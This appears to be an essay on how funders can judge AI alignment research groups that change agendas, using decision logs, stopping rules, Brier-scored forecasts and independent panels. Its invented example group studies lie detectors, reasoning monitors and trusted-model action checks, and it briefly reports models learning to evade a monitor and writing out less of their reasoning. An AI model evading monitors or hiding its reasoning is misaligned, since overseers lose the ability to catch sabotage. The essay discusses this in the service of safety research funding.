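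As in the first section's example, a funder learns very little about a group from one failed agenda, but a donor can learn more about the funder from its whole portfolio. Suppose each grant has a 5 per cent chance of a major success if the funder is skilled and a 2 per cent chance if not, and a donor thinks the two kinds of funder are equally likely. After one failed grant, the probability that the funder is skilled falls from 50 to 49 per cent. After 60 failures in a row, it is 13 per cent. In practice, the portfolio is less informative than this because alignment projects can fail for the same reason. For example, all 60 might fail if AI companies adopted a design that none of the groups had studied.

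It can also be hard to tell a failure from a success. Open Philanthropy once paid for a programme that helped 58 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, short of its goal of 150. The funder decided not to renew the grant, largely because American farmers had shown less interest than expected. Davis adds in a footnote that two of the farms later secured 59 visas for Haitians without the programme. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million in grants to campaigns that persuaded more than 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Davis concedes that much or all of this apparent success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the grants.

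Scoring old predictions is a good habit, and *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) includes predictions among the things staff should consider before they approve a grant. But many predictions become less informative when a group changes its agenda. If an investigator gave the invented group a 40 per cent chance of erasing dangerous knowledge from three models, and the group then changed its agenda, scoring that prediction at month 24 would show only that the group hadn't done it. A prediction about what the group would do if its method failed a retraining test would still be worth scoring.

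One risk-tolerant fund manager has said that the bar tends to be higher for renewals than for first grants, because a funder will try a long shot once but won't pay again for something that clearly isn't working. This makes sense for a project that continues unchanged. But when a group has just changed its agenda, the old agenda clearly isn't working and the new one has barely started, so the funder has to decide whether to treat the application as a renewal or another first grant.

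Funders could avoid the problem by backing people rather than plans. Open Philanthropy said it had received a fair amount of advice to do so, because ideas change a lot as a project goes on. It replied that people are often very difficult to evaluate reliably, especially those without much of a track record. A pivot is one of the few occasions when outsiders can assess a group's judgment, but only if they know what the group knew at the time.

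Some funders infer too much from their successes. Manifund is a platform where selected individuals give away other people's money. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", and gives the example of $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant. Manifund may well have chosen wisely, but a later grant shows only that another funder was impressed, as it did at the Australian stroke centre. It does not yet show that the research worked. A few successes also prove little unless donors know how many other grants Manifund made and how those turned out.

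### The complaint about informal methods

In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety funders judge applications informally and subjectively. Several had rejected the group, and it had run out of money. The rejection letters contained no scores and few reasons. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, such as track record and strategic judgment, but said it weighed them holistically. The critic had helped run grant rounds for homelessness services. Judges in those rounds gave a set number of points for measured results, such as the share of clients who got health insurance, and everyone could see the totals.

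The complaint was mainly about grants for AI governance (work on laws and policy), and the critic had an obvious grievance. But the funders' replies, as the critic reported them, also apply to research. One grant-maker worried that groups would chase any target they were given, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff if meetings earned points. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and that theirs deliberately employed people with different principles.

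Another of its managers once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later came to think that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to make their best guess. For example, Paul Christiano's forecast for the Alignment Research Center, a fall in the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent, would be 4,000 micro-dooms, but no funder could check whether the right number was 4,000 or four.

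AISI has five formal criteria, so the claim that no functional fund has any is wrong. Gaming is a more serious worry for alignment research than for homeless shelters, because a bed provided only to earn points is still useful, while a better score on a bad benchmark is not. If a funder had given points for accurate sparse autoencoders in 2024, Google DeepMind's team would have scored well on work it now regards as a tactical mistake. Giving points for keeping promises would penalise groups whenever they changed their agendas.

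However, the critic's proposal would let grant-makers overrule the score if they wrote down why. Research groups would probably find the written reasons more useful than the score. A group that knew why its funder had believed in agenda A would know what it needed to tell the funder when A ran into trouble.

### Outside reviews and their limits

Donors who don't trust a funder's account of its own work can find few independent reviews. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, reviews funders rather than research groups. Since 2023 it had relied on two funds for catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and one run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy, but both are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and that only one, which works on nuclear weapons, was ready for an evaluation.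 The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to a review in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to assess.

The Unjournal evaluates individual papers. It asks each organisation to suggest one for review, though it may also choose an influential one itself. A group that picks its own paper will presumably pick a good one, and a failed agenda may not have produced a paper at all. Others have proposed reviewing AI safety groups by counting citations, which is easy, but citations take years to accumulate. A group that had abandoned a popular method would keep getting credit for it, and its new work would look poor by comparison.

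### Donors with new money

Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money for causes such as reducing the risks of AI, some of it from people who can sell shares in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public offerings. Most of what is known about how these donors will choose groups comes from organisations that hope to advise them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but most of that money depends on very few advisers. The table gives figures, many of them estimates, from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for some existing funders.

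| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected giving in 2026 | Full-time staff or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Not known | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million | 2 |
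| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million | 1 |

On these figures, each staff member at Coefficient Giving would be responsible for about $14 million in 2026, and each at the OpenAI Foundation for $125 million. Someone responsible for that much money can't closely follow the reasoning of many research groups. Mowshowitz expects that, by default, busy new donors will choose safe, easily understood projects or give their money to cautious intermediaries. A group that has just dropped its agenda is risky and hard to understand, so it could struggle to raise money even when far more is available.

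Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses a version of SFF's method, but evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Participants can choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each, or bring their own. The first participants included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and its organizers expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round.

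Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money they direct, so someone whose advice moves $5 million earns $100,000. This could attract capable people who would otherwise be too busy. But evaluators earn the fee when the money moves, whether or not the research succeeds, so they have a reason to recommend groups that donors will like. A donor choosing between evaluators would want to see what each predicted about past grants. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would spend some of its remaining money through the platform, one reader also pointed out that the field is small enough that many evaluators will know the applicants personally.

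### What funders need from an evaluation

The funder's most urgent need is to decide, by a fixed date, whether to renew the grant, for how much and for how long. For the invented group, it would need to know whether the retraining experiment was sound, how soon the researchers acted on it, what else they considered before choosing B, and what they expect B to show in the next year. An investigator at Coefficient Giving could ask all this on the phone, but the answers would come from people applying for money. An evaluator who had sat in on the group's discussions could confirm or correct those answers, though the researchers might say less in the discussions if they knew the evaluator might do this.

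Funders also have to compare groups, because a grant to one leaves less money for the others. SFF's recommenders have to judge what an extra $100,000 would be worth at each of more than 200 organisations. Developmental evaluation is poorly suited to this. The evaluator knows one group well and changes the questions as that group's work changes, so two evaluators' reports would be hard to compare. A funder could also ask every evaluator to answer the same few questions, such as how long the group took to act on bad news. The answers would help the funder choose between two interpretability teams, but not decide whether interpretability deserves more money than mathematical theory.

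Finally, most funders answer to someone else. Recommenders answer to Tallinn, AISI answers to its partners and the taxpayer, and the Transformative AI Fund has asked donors to judge it by its quarterly reports. These people can't tell a skilled funder from a lucky one unless they see the whole list of grants, with a line or two on each group that dropped its promised work and why the funder kept paying or stopped. They don't need to know what happened at every meeting, and some groups' research is too sensitive to describe.

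## A design that separates feedback from the funder's verdict

Funders can reasonably object that developmental evaluation avoids judgment. The evaluator joins the team, shares its values and helps it change course, but nobody has to say whether the work was worth the money. A group could spend millions of dollars on three agendas, abandon two of them and describe all of it as learning. FSG's *Evaluating Social Innovation*, which recommends the approach to grantmakers, acknowledges that it raises challenging questions about accountability and rigour.

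### Accountability for learning

In *Emergent Developmental Evaluation Developments*, Patton (2021) writes that people using developmental evaluation judge the merit and effectiveness of the work throughout, rather than waiting for the end of, say, a three-year grant. The evaluator interprets the findings together with the innovators, their funders and their supporters, rather than reaching these judgments independently. That is a sensible way to decide what to do next, but a poor way to decide whether a group deserves more money, because the group helps to write its own assessment.

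Patton also holds that innovators answer above all to themselves. In *Evaluation for the Way We Work*, an earlier article in Nonprofit Quarterly, he describes them constantly asking whether they are facing reality and staying true to their vision. Many alignment researchers probably ask themselves this, since they believe a great deal depends on their work. But a funder can't see them doing it, and equally sincere researchers disagree about which agendas are hopeless.

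Patton gave a more useful reply at a seminar in the Netherlands, which Guijt, Kusters and colleagues (2012) wrote up. He said that holding people to their original intentions was rigid. He would let them redefine their goals if they documented which assumptions had proved false. His example was Canada's International Development Research Centre, which tells the government what it accomplished and justifies what it did not do. An outsider can check such a record, especially if the group wrote down its assumptions before testing them.

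The Blandin Foundation, which supports rural communities in Minnesota, worked out a fuller answer with Patton's help. *Mountain of Accountability* (Patton, 2014) describes three levels of accountability.

| Level | Main questions | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic accountability | Did we do the work as planned and authorised, and did we do it to a basic standard? | Financial audits, staff reviews, routine reports from grantees |
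| Accountability for impact | Are we getting the results we wanted, building good relationships and using what we learn? | Major programme evaluations, surveys of grantees and the public |
| Accountability for learning, development and adaptation | How is the world changing? Do we take our own strategy seriously? How are our partners connected, and do the parts of our work fit together? | Developmental evaluation, regular reflection by staff |

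This partly answers the objection, because Blandin uses developmental evaluation only at the third level and assesses impact with other evaluations. But Blandin designed the levels to examine its own work, and none of the questions covers what else the money could have bought. An alignment group could be well managed, produce good papers and adapt intelligently, and still be a worse use of $4 million than another group the funder turned down.

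*Shifting Mindsets* (Holley and Parkhurst, 2019), written by two Walton Family Foundation staff members, comes closer to what a funder needs. Holley and Parkhurst point out that all of a foundation's resources have alternative uses. They favour "strategic accountability", which means asking whether people made the best decisions they realistically could as conditions changed, but they note that this leaves out what should happen when people didn't. They write that most of us are happy to see a restaurant close if it serves bad food, but funders resist leaving a hard-working nonprofit that keeps failing. That resistance is probably stronger in alignment, a small field where many grant-makers know the researchers personally.

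In *Are you really ready for developmental evaluation?*, Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation writes that boards will inevitably ask about impact, probably too early. Beer advises the people who commission evaluations to expect the question and to protect the evaluator from a change of purpose halfway through. This advice helps keep the feedback useful, but someone still has to answer the board's question.

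### When the evaluator also decides the money

The evaluator who gives staff feedback should not also judge them for the funder, because staff might then hide bad news. FutureEd's *The Human Side of Teacher Evaluation* describes the same problem in schools. When the same classroom observation is used both to help a teacher and to judge her, showing a weakness may bring her useful advice but also makes her more likely to lose her job.

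A researcher whose method has just failed a rough test faces a similar choice. If she tells the evaluator, the group might drop the method months earlier. But if the evaluator also advises the funder, telling them might put 15 salaries at risk over a result that could be a mistake, so she will be tempted to rerun the test a few times first.

Large organisations have trouble with this too. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation* says that assigning and checking ratings distracts staff from learning, and that learning has "taken a backseat to accountability". Heath (2025), who used to work there, says that all internal evaluation units in public bodies struggle to balance learning and accountability, and that the balance depends on how independent the unit is.

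Holley and Parkhurst think people exaggerate the conflict between learning and accountability. They argue that staff can't learn much without knowing how their results compare with what they expected, and that having to explain a decision can make staff think harder about it. They accept that fear hinders learning, but they blame badly designed accountability systems for much of that fear. They are right that both purposes need the same records. A forecast that turned out wrong helps a team plan its next experiment and helps a funder judge the team.

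The World Food Programme tried to serve both learning and accountability in one evaluation of its response to Covid-19. The evaluators discussed their findings so far with groups of staff from headquarters and country offices. For accountability, they also assessed whether aid still reached people safely and whether the agency kept to humanitarian principles. Patton, who advised on the evaluation, wrote about it while it was still under way, so we can't tell from his account whether staff spoke more freely as a result.

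A safer arrangement is to share the records but have different people give the feedback and judge the work for the funder. Patton suggested something similar at the Dutch seminar, where an internal evaluator "keeps the books", as Guijt and colleagues put it, and an external one audits them. He also said that somebody inside the work is in no position to assess its merit and worth, and that a programme needs more outside checking the more it claims to have achieved. Alignment groups often claim their work could help prevent a catastrophe.

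### An invented group with two pivots

Alder is an invented nonprofit, and all the figures about it are made up to show how the design would work. It has 15 staff and spends $4 million a year, all from one funder. One of the 15 is an embedded evaluator, who costs $200,000 a year, or 5 per cent of the budget. In three years Alder pivots twice:

1. It begins with lie detectors, which read a model's internal activity to tell when the model is lying.
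2. In month 10 it moves to monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.
3. In month 25 it moves to checking what models do, by having a weaker but trusted model review each action before it takes effect.

The evaluator costs $600,000 over the three years. The rest of Alder costs about $317,000 a month, so Alder recovers the evaluator's cost if the whole group leaves its failing agendas a total of 1.9 months sooner. If each of the other 14 people spends one hour of every 40-hour week with the evaluator, that adds $95,000 a year, and Alder must save 2.8 months instead. With two pivots, the evaluator has two chances to save that time, but the USAID pilots offer no evidence on whether evaluators do.

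The evaluator starts in month 1. The International Development Research Centre found that learning in its five-year programmes was overwhelmingly concentrated in the first nine months. Patton adds that nobody recorded much of it. An evaluator who arrived for a midterm review would have to reconstruct it from people's memories.

Alder keeps a decision log, as Beer recommends, and includes the options the team rejected. These are five of its entries.

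| Month | Decision | Evidence and rejected options | What the team expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Put all researchers on lie detectors | Detectors work on simple lies in small models. Rejected written reasoning because other groups study it | 70% chance of catching at least 60% of a new kind of lie by month 9 |
| 5 | Postpone a rough version of the main test | Two researchers wanted to run it now. The leaders wanted better data first | The delay will not matter |
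| 10 | Stop work on lie detectors and move to written reasoning | The best detector caught 38% of the new lies. Rejected a larger version costing $600,000 | 60% chance of catching at least 80% of planted sabotage by month 15 |
| 16 | Test whether models can learn to evade the monitor | The monitor caught 84% of planted sabotage. Rejected an immediate public release | 30% chance of still catching 80% by month 22 |
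| 25 | Move to checking actions | The catch rate fell to 55% in month 22, and the newest models write out less of their reasoning. Rejected a return to lie detectors | 80% chance of blocking at least 90% of planted attacks by month 30 |

Each entry takes a few minutes to write. A final report would be most likely to leave out the month-5 entry, because it records what looked at the time like a minor scheduling decision.

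### A rule for giving up

In month 2 the team also writes a stopping rule:

*If the best detector catches fewer than 50 per cent of a new kind of lie by the end of month 9, while wrongly flagging no more than one honest answer in 100, we will stop work on detectors within 30 days. We may extend the deadline once, by six weeks, if an outside researcher finds a fault in the test.*

The limit on false alarms matters because a detector that flagged every answer would catch every lie. The outside researcher is there to keep the team from dropping a good idea because of a bad experiment, and allowing only one extension stops the team from getting more time by finding a new fault every six weeks. If the detector had caught between 50 and 60 per cent of lies, the team could have carried on but would have had to record that the result was worse than it expected.

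The researchers draft the stopping rule themselves because they know the experiment best. The evaluator asks whether they would follow it, and what they would say in month 9 to get out of it. The funder doesn't choose the number, because researchers who regard a stopping rule as the funder's idea will probably look for ways around it. At the Walton Family Foundation, grantees usually help set their own targets, but Holley and Parkhurst report that in a 2017 survey 13 per cent thought the foundation had played too strong a role, and one complained that a funder's preference "carries inordinate weight".

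No stopping rule fully covered Alder's second pivot, because it was partly a response to a change in other people's models. The Walton Family Foundation faced a similar change. It had aimed to have 580 Teach for America teachers working in the Arkansas and Mississippi Delta, but Teach for America changed how it recruited and placed teachers, and the number working there fell sharply. At its midterm review, the foundation decided to study the causes of the teacher shortage and look for other ways to recruit. For Alder, the equivalent questions are how soon it noticed that models were writing out less of their reasoning, and whether other groups had noticed earlier.

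### Scoring the forecasts

The team can score its forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are. For each forecast, one takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability and *o* is the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

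| Month written | Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A detector catches 60% of a new kind of lie by month 9 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 2 | Alder publishes its collection of lies by month 6 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 10 | The monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage by month 15 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 10 | An AI company tries the monitor by month 20 | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
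| 16 | The monitor still catches 80% after models train to evade it, by month 22 | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| 25 | Checking actions blocks 90% of planted attacks by month 30 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.95, so Alder's score is 0.95 / 6, or about 0.16. That is better than always forecasting 50 per cent, but six forecasts are too few to show much. If all six of Alder's probabilities had been exactly right, its expected score would have been 0.19, and luck could easily have moved the actual score by 0.07 in either direction.

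The individual forecasts are more useful than the average. Alder was most wrong about the lie detectors, on which it had based its first agenda, so the evaluator should ask where the 70 per cent came from. Staff write down their probabilities separately before they discuss them, and the log records the range as well as the middle value. If the founder said 90 per cent and three junior researchers said 30, the group should discuss the difference before it works on the idea for seven months.

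### Who sees what

Alder, the evaluator and the funder agree at the start on who may read each record.

| Record | Staff | Evaluator | Panel | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversations with the evaluator | Only their own | Yes | No | No |
| Notes from meetings and weekly feedback | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decision log, forecasts and stopping rules | Yes | Yes | At the review | No |
| One-page notice of each pivot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
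| Yearly accounts and list of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel's report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This roughly follows Blandin's three levels. The funder uses the yearly accounts to check basic management, the panel judges results, and the evaluator helps the team learn.

Once a month the evaluator sends a copy of the log to the panel's secretary, who doesn't open it until the review. Alder can add to the log later but can't quietly rewrite what it believed in month 2. At the review, the evaluator confirms that the log is accurate and complete, but gives no opinion on whether Alder deserves more money. The evaluator breaks silence only for fraud or serious danger, and everybody knows this from the first day. If some of the research is secret, the panel members sign the same confidentiality agreement as the staff.

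The funder pays for the evaluator through a separate part of the grant, so Alder saves nothing by leaving the post empty. Alder chooses the evaluator and must explain any dismissal to the panel. Beer suggests tying an evaluator's pay to regular performance reviews, because nobody can list the right reports in advance. But an evaluator whose pay depends on the opinion of Alder's leaders has a reason to please them, so the chair of the panel should take part in the reviews and also ask junior staff for their views.

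These arrangements reduce the temptation to hide bad news but don't remove it. Staff know that the panel will eventually read the log, so they may try to keep embarrassing decisions out of it. It helps that the log records what the group decided but not who said what. The month-5 entry mentions two researchers without naming them, although in a group of 15 their colleagues will know who they are.

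### What the panel decides

In month 32, four months before the grant ends, the funder asks an independent panel for a verdict. The panel consists of a specialist in monitoring AI models, an alignment researcher with a different agenda, and an experienced grant-maker from another field. None of them has published with Alder's staff or competed with Alder for money in the past three years. Each works for five days at $1,500 a day, so the panel costs $22,500, or about 0.2 per cent of the $12 million grant.

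The panel sends Alder its hardest questions a month before they meet. Holley and Parkhurst advise that nobody should first hear a hard question at the meeting where leaders decide on renewal. The panel then judges three things.

**The quality of the decisions.** People who know how a project turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. To limit this, panel members read the log one entry at a time and write down what they would have done at each point before reading on. They think starting with lie detectors was reasonable and that Alder was right to stop in month 10. They criticise the decision in month 5. If the rough test would have given the same answer, the delay wasted four months, or about $1.3 million, which is more than twice the evaluator's cost for all three years. The evaluator had recorded the disagreement but could not make the leaders run the test.

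**The value of the outputs.** The panel asks two outside specialists to review the main papers and try the software. They find that the failed experiment was sound and that two other groups have since used Alder's collection of lies. No company adopted the monitor. The early results on checking actions look good, but nobody outside Alder has repeated them. The panel considers the outputs useful but modest for $12 million.

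The panel compares renewing Alder's grant with the likely alternative use of the money. The $12 million already spent matters for judging whether Alder succeeded, but not for judging whether the next $4 million would be well spent. The funder shows the panel the best application it would have to reject to renew Alder's grant. Each member then estimates how much money that group would need to do as much good as Alder could do with another $4 million. The estimates are $3 million, $4.5 million and $5 million. The middle estimate slightly favours Alder, but the members disagree so much that a one-year renewal would make more sense than another three-year grant. The panel also asks whether another funder would step in if this one left. If so, this funder's money would make less difference at Alder.

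These estimates are little better than educated guesses, but a funder that renews one grant and rejects another makes the same comparison, usually without writing it down. The funder may overrule the panel if it gives Alder its reasons in writing.

### Why a good story is weak evidence

Without a log, the panel would have to rely mostly on Alder's own account of the three years, which could be persuasive without being accurate. The Nonprofit Quarterly article describes Hope Community, a Minneapolis housing group that tried running its own construction company and gave it up, "learning quickly about the limits of that strategy". That may be true, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone, and the same goes for the lessons learned in the first section's invented reports.

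Suppose a funder thinks that 30 per cent of the groups it supports are strong, meaning likely to do useful research if it keeps funding them. Suppose also that 80 per cent of strong groups and 70 per cent of weak ones can tell a convincing story about how they learned and pivoted. Out of 1,000 groups, 300 are strong and 240 of those tell the story. Of the 700 weak groups, 490 tell it. So the chance that a group with a convincing story is strong is 240 / (240 + 490), or about 33 per cent. That is barely above the 30 per cent the funder started with, so the story is almost no help in identifying strong groups.

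Suppose the funder looks for groups that wrote a stopping rule in advance and acted on it promptly once the result came in. If 60 per cent of 300 strong groups and 15 per cent of 700 weak ones do this, 180 strong groups and 105 weak ones will pass. The chance that a group that passes is strong is 180 / (180 + 105), or about 63 per cent. For a group that doesn't pass, the chance is about 17 per cent.

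| Evidence | Strong groups that show it | Weak groups that show it | Chance that a group showing it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| "We learned and pivoted" | 80% | 70% | 33% |
| Acted promptly on an earlier stopping rule | 60% | 15% | 63% |

If the funder renews only the groups that are more likely to be strong than weak, the story never changes its decision, but the stopping rule does. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for alignment groups. The difference between the two kinds of evidence is still plausible, because anyone can tell a good story afterwards, but acting on a stopping rule means giving up months of work.

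The calculation doesn't measure how well a group chooses problems. A group that stops promptly has shown discipline and honesty, but it could still choose one hopeless agenda after another and abandon each on time. The panel therefore has to look at the research as well as the log.

### Smaller budgets

A five-person group with the same cost per person as Alder would spend about $1.3 million a year. A full-time evaluator would cost 15 per cent of that and a half-time one 7.5 per cent. If three such groups shared one full-time evaluator, each would pay 5 per cent of its budget, the same share as Alder.

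In New Zealand, the evaluators Appleton-Dyer and Field (*Accountability and development?*, 2017) spread their help much more thinly across community projects against bullying and the exclusion of disabled people. Each project had between $10,000 and $100,000 and generally about a year to spend it. The evaluators taught evaluation at two-day meetings led by the funder, answered questions on call and visited some projects, but most project leaders had to collect and interpret their own data.

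The funder also required the projects to answer three standard questions: how much did they do, how well did they do it, and was anyone better off? The questions helped the projects choose simple measures and gave the funder something to compare. But they also pushed project leaders towards counting things, and Appleton-Dyer and Field found that they didn't encourage leaders to change course. Some leaders were reluctant to change even when their project wasn't working. One small organisation surveyed people about how accessible its event was, then found that most respondents had no accessibility needs.

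Light support of this kind can teach a group to keep better records, but it probably won't make reluctant leaders change direction. A small alignment group may get more from paying one sceptical outsider for a few hours a month than from paying for general training. The group keeps its own log, writes one stopping rule for each agenda and sends dated copies to the outsider, who asks about anything that seems to be missing. The main drawback is that nobody independent hears what junior researchers say in meetings. Patton advises budgeting for developmental evaluation in stages, so a group could start this way and pay for more help before a big decision.

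Funders can save money on panels too. A funder with 40 small grants could fully review eight, chosen at random, for about $180,000. Every group would then have a one in five chance of being reviewed, which would give it a reason to keep its log in order.

Groups should not economise on technical skill. An evaluator who knew nothing about machine learning might have accepted a lie detector that worked only on lies a model admits to in writing. Few people know both machine learning and evaluation. Patton quotes Cabaj's suggestion that a lead evaluator could draw on a network of others with different skills. Alder could reserve $20,000 of the evaluator's $200,000 to pay specialists for ten days a year at $2,000 a day. The evaluator would still need to understand enough machine learning to know when to call them.

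### How a group could game the rules

Once money depends on stopping rules and forecasts, groups will learn to write them in ways that make the group look good. The easiest way to do this is to add near-certain forecasts, such as "we will hold our annual retreat". If Alder added ten of these at 95 per cent and all ten happened, its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.06. The panel can prevent this by scoring only forecasts that influenced a decision in the log. It can also ask an outsider to forecast the same events and compare the scores.

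A weak group could also write a stopping rule for a minor project that it wanted to end anyway, then stop on time and take credit for its discipline. If this tactic raised the share of weak groups that pass from 15 to 45 per cent, passing would raise the chance that a group is strong from 30 to only 36 per cent, which is nearly as uninformative as the story. So the rule has to cover the group's main agenda, and when the group writes it, an outside specialist should check that the method could realistically fail.

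Leaders may make the real decisions in private and put only the tidy ones in the log. The evaluator will notice some of this. The panel can also compare the log with records that are harder to fake, such as computing bills and the change history of the group's code. If the bills show that Alder stopped training lie detectors in month 7, but its leaders logged the stop in month 10, the panel should ask why.

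The opposite problem is harder to detect. A group that knows funders admire quick decisions to stop may abandon a promising agenda at the first bad result. The panel should check whether the evidence justified each pivot, and give no credit for the number of pivots. It should also treat a well-argued decision to break a stopping rule as a possible sign of good judgment, provided the group wrote down its reasons before it knew the outcome.

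Rules like Alder's don't suit mathematical theory such as MIRI's, which had no early test. A theory group can instead limit how long it will continue without a result that a named outside specialist considers real progress. The group could most easily game this system through its choice of specialist, so the panel should approve the specialist before the work begins.
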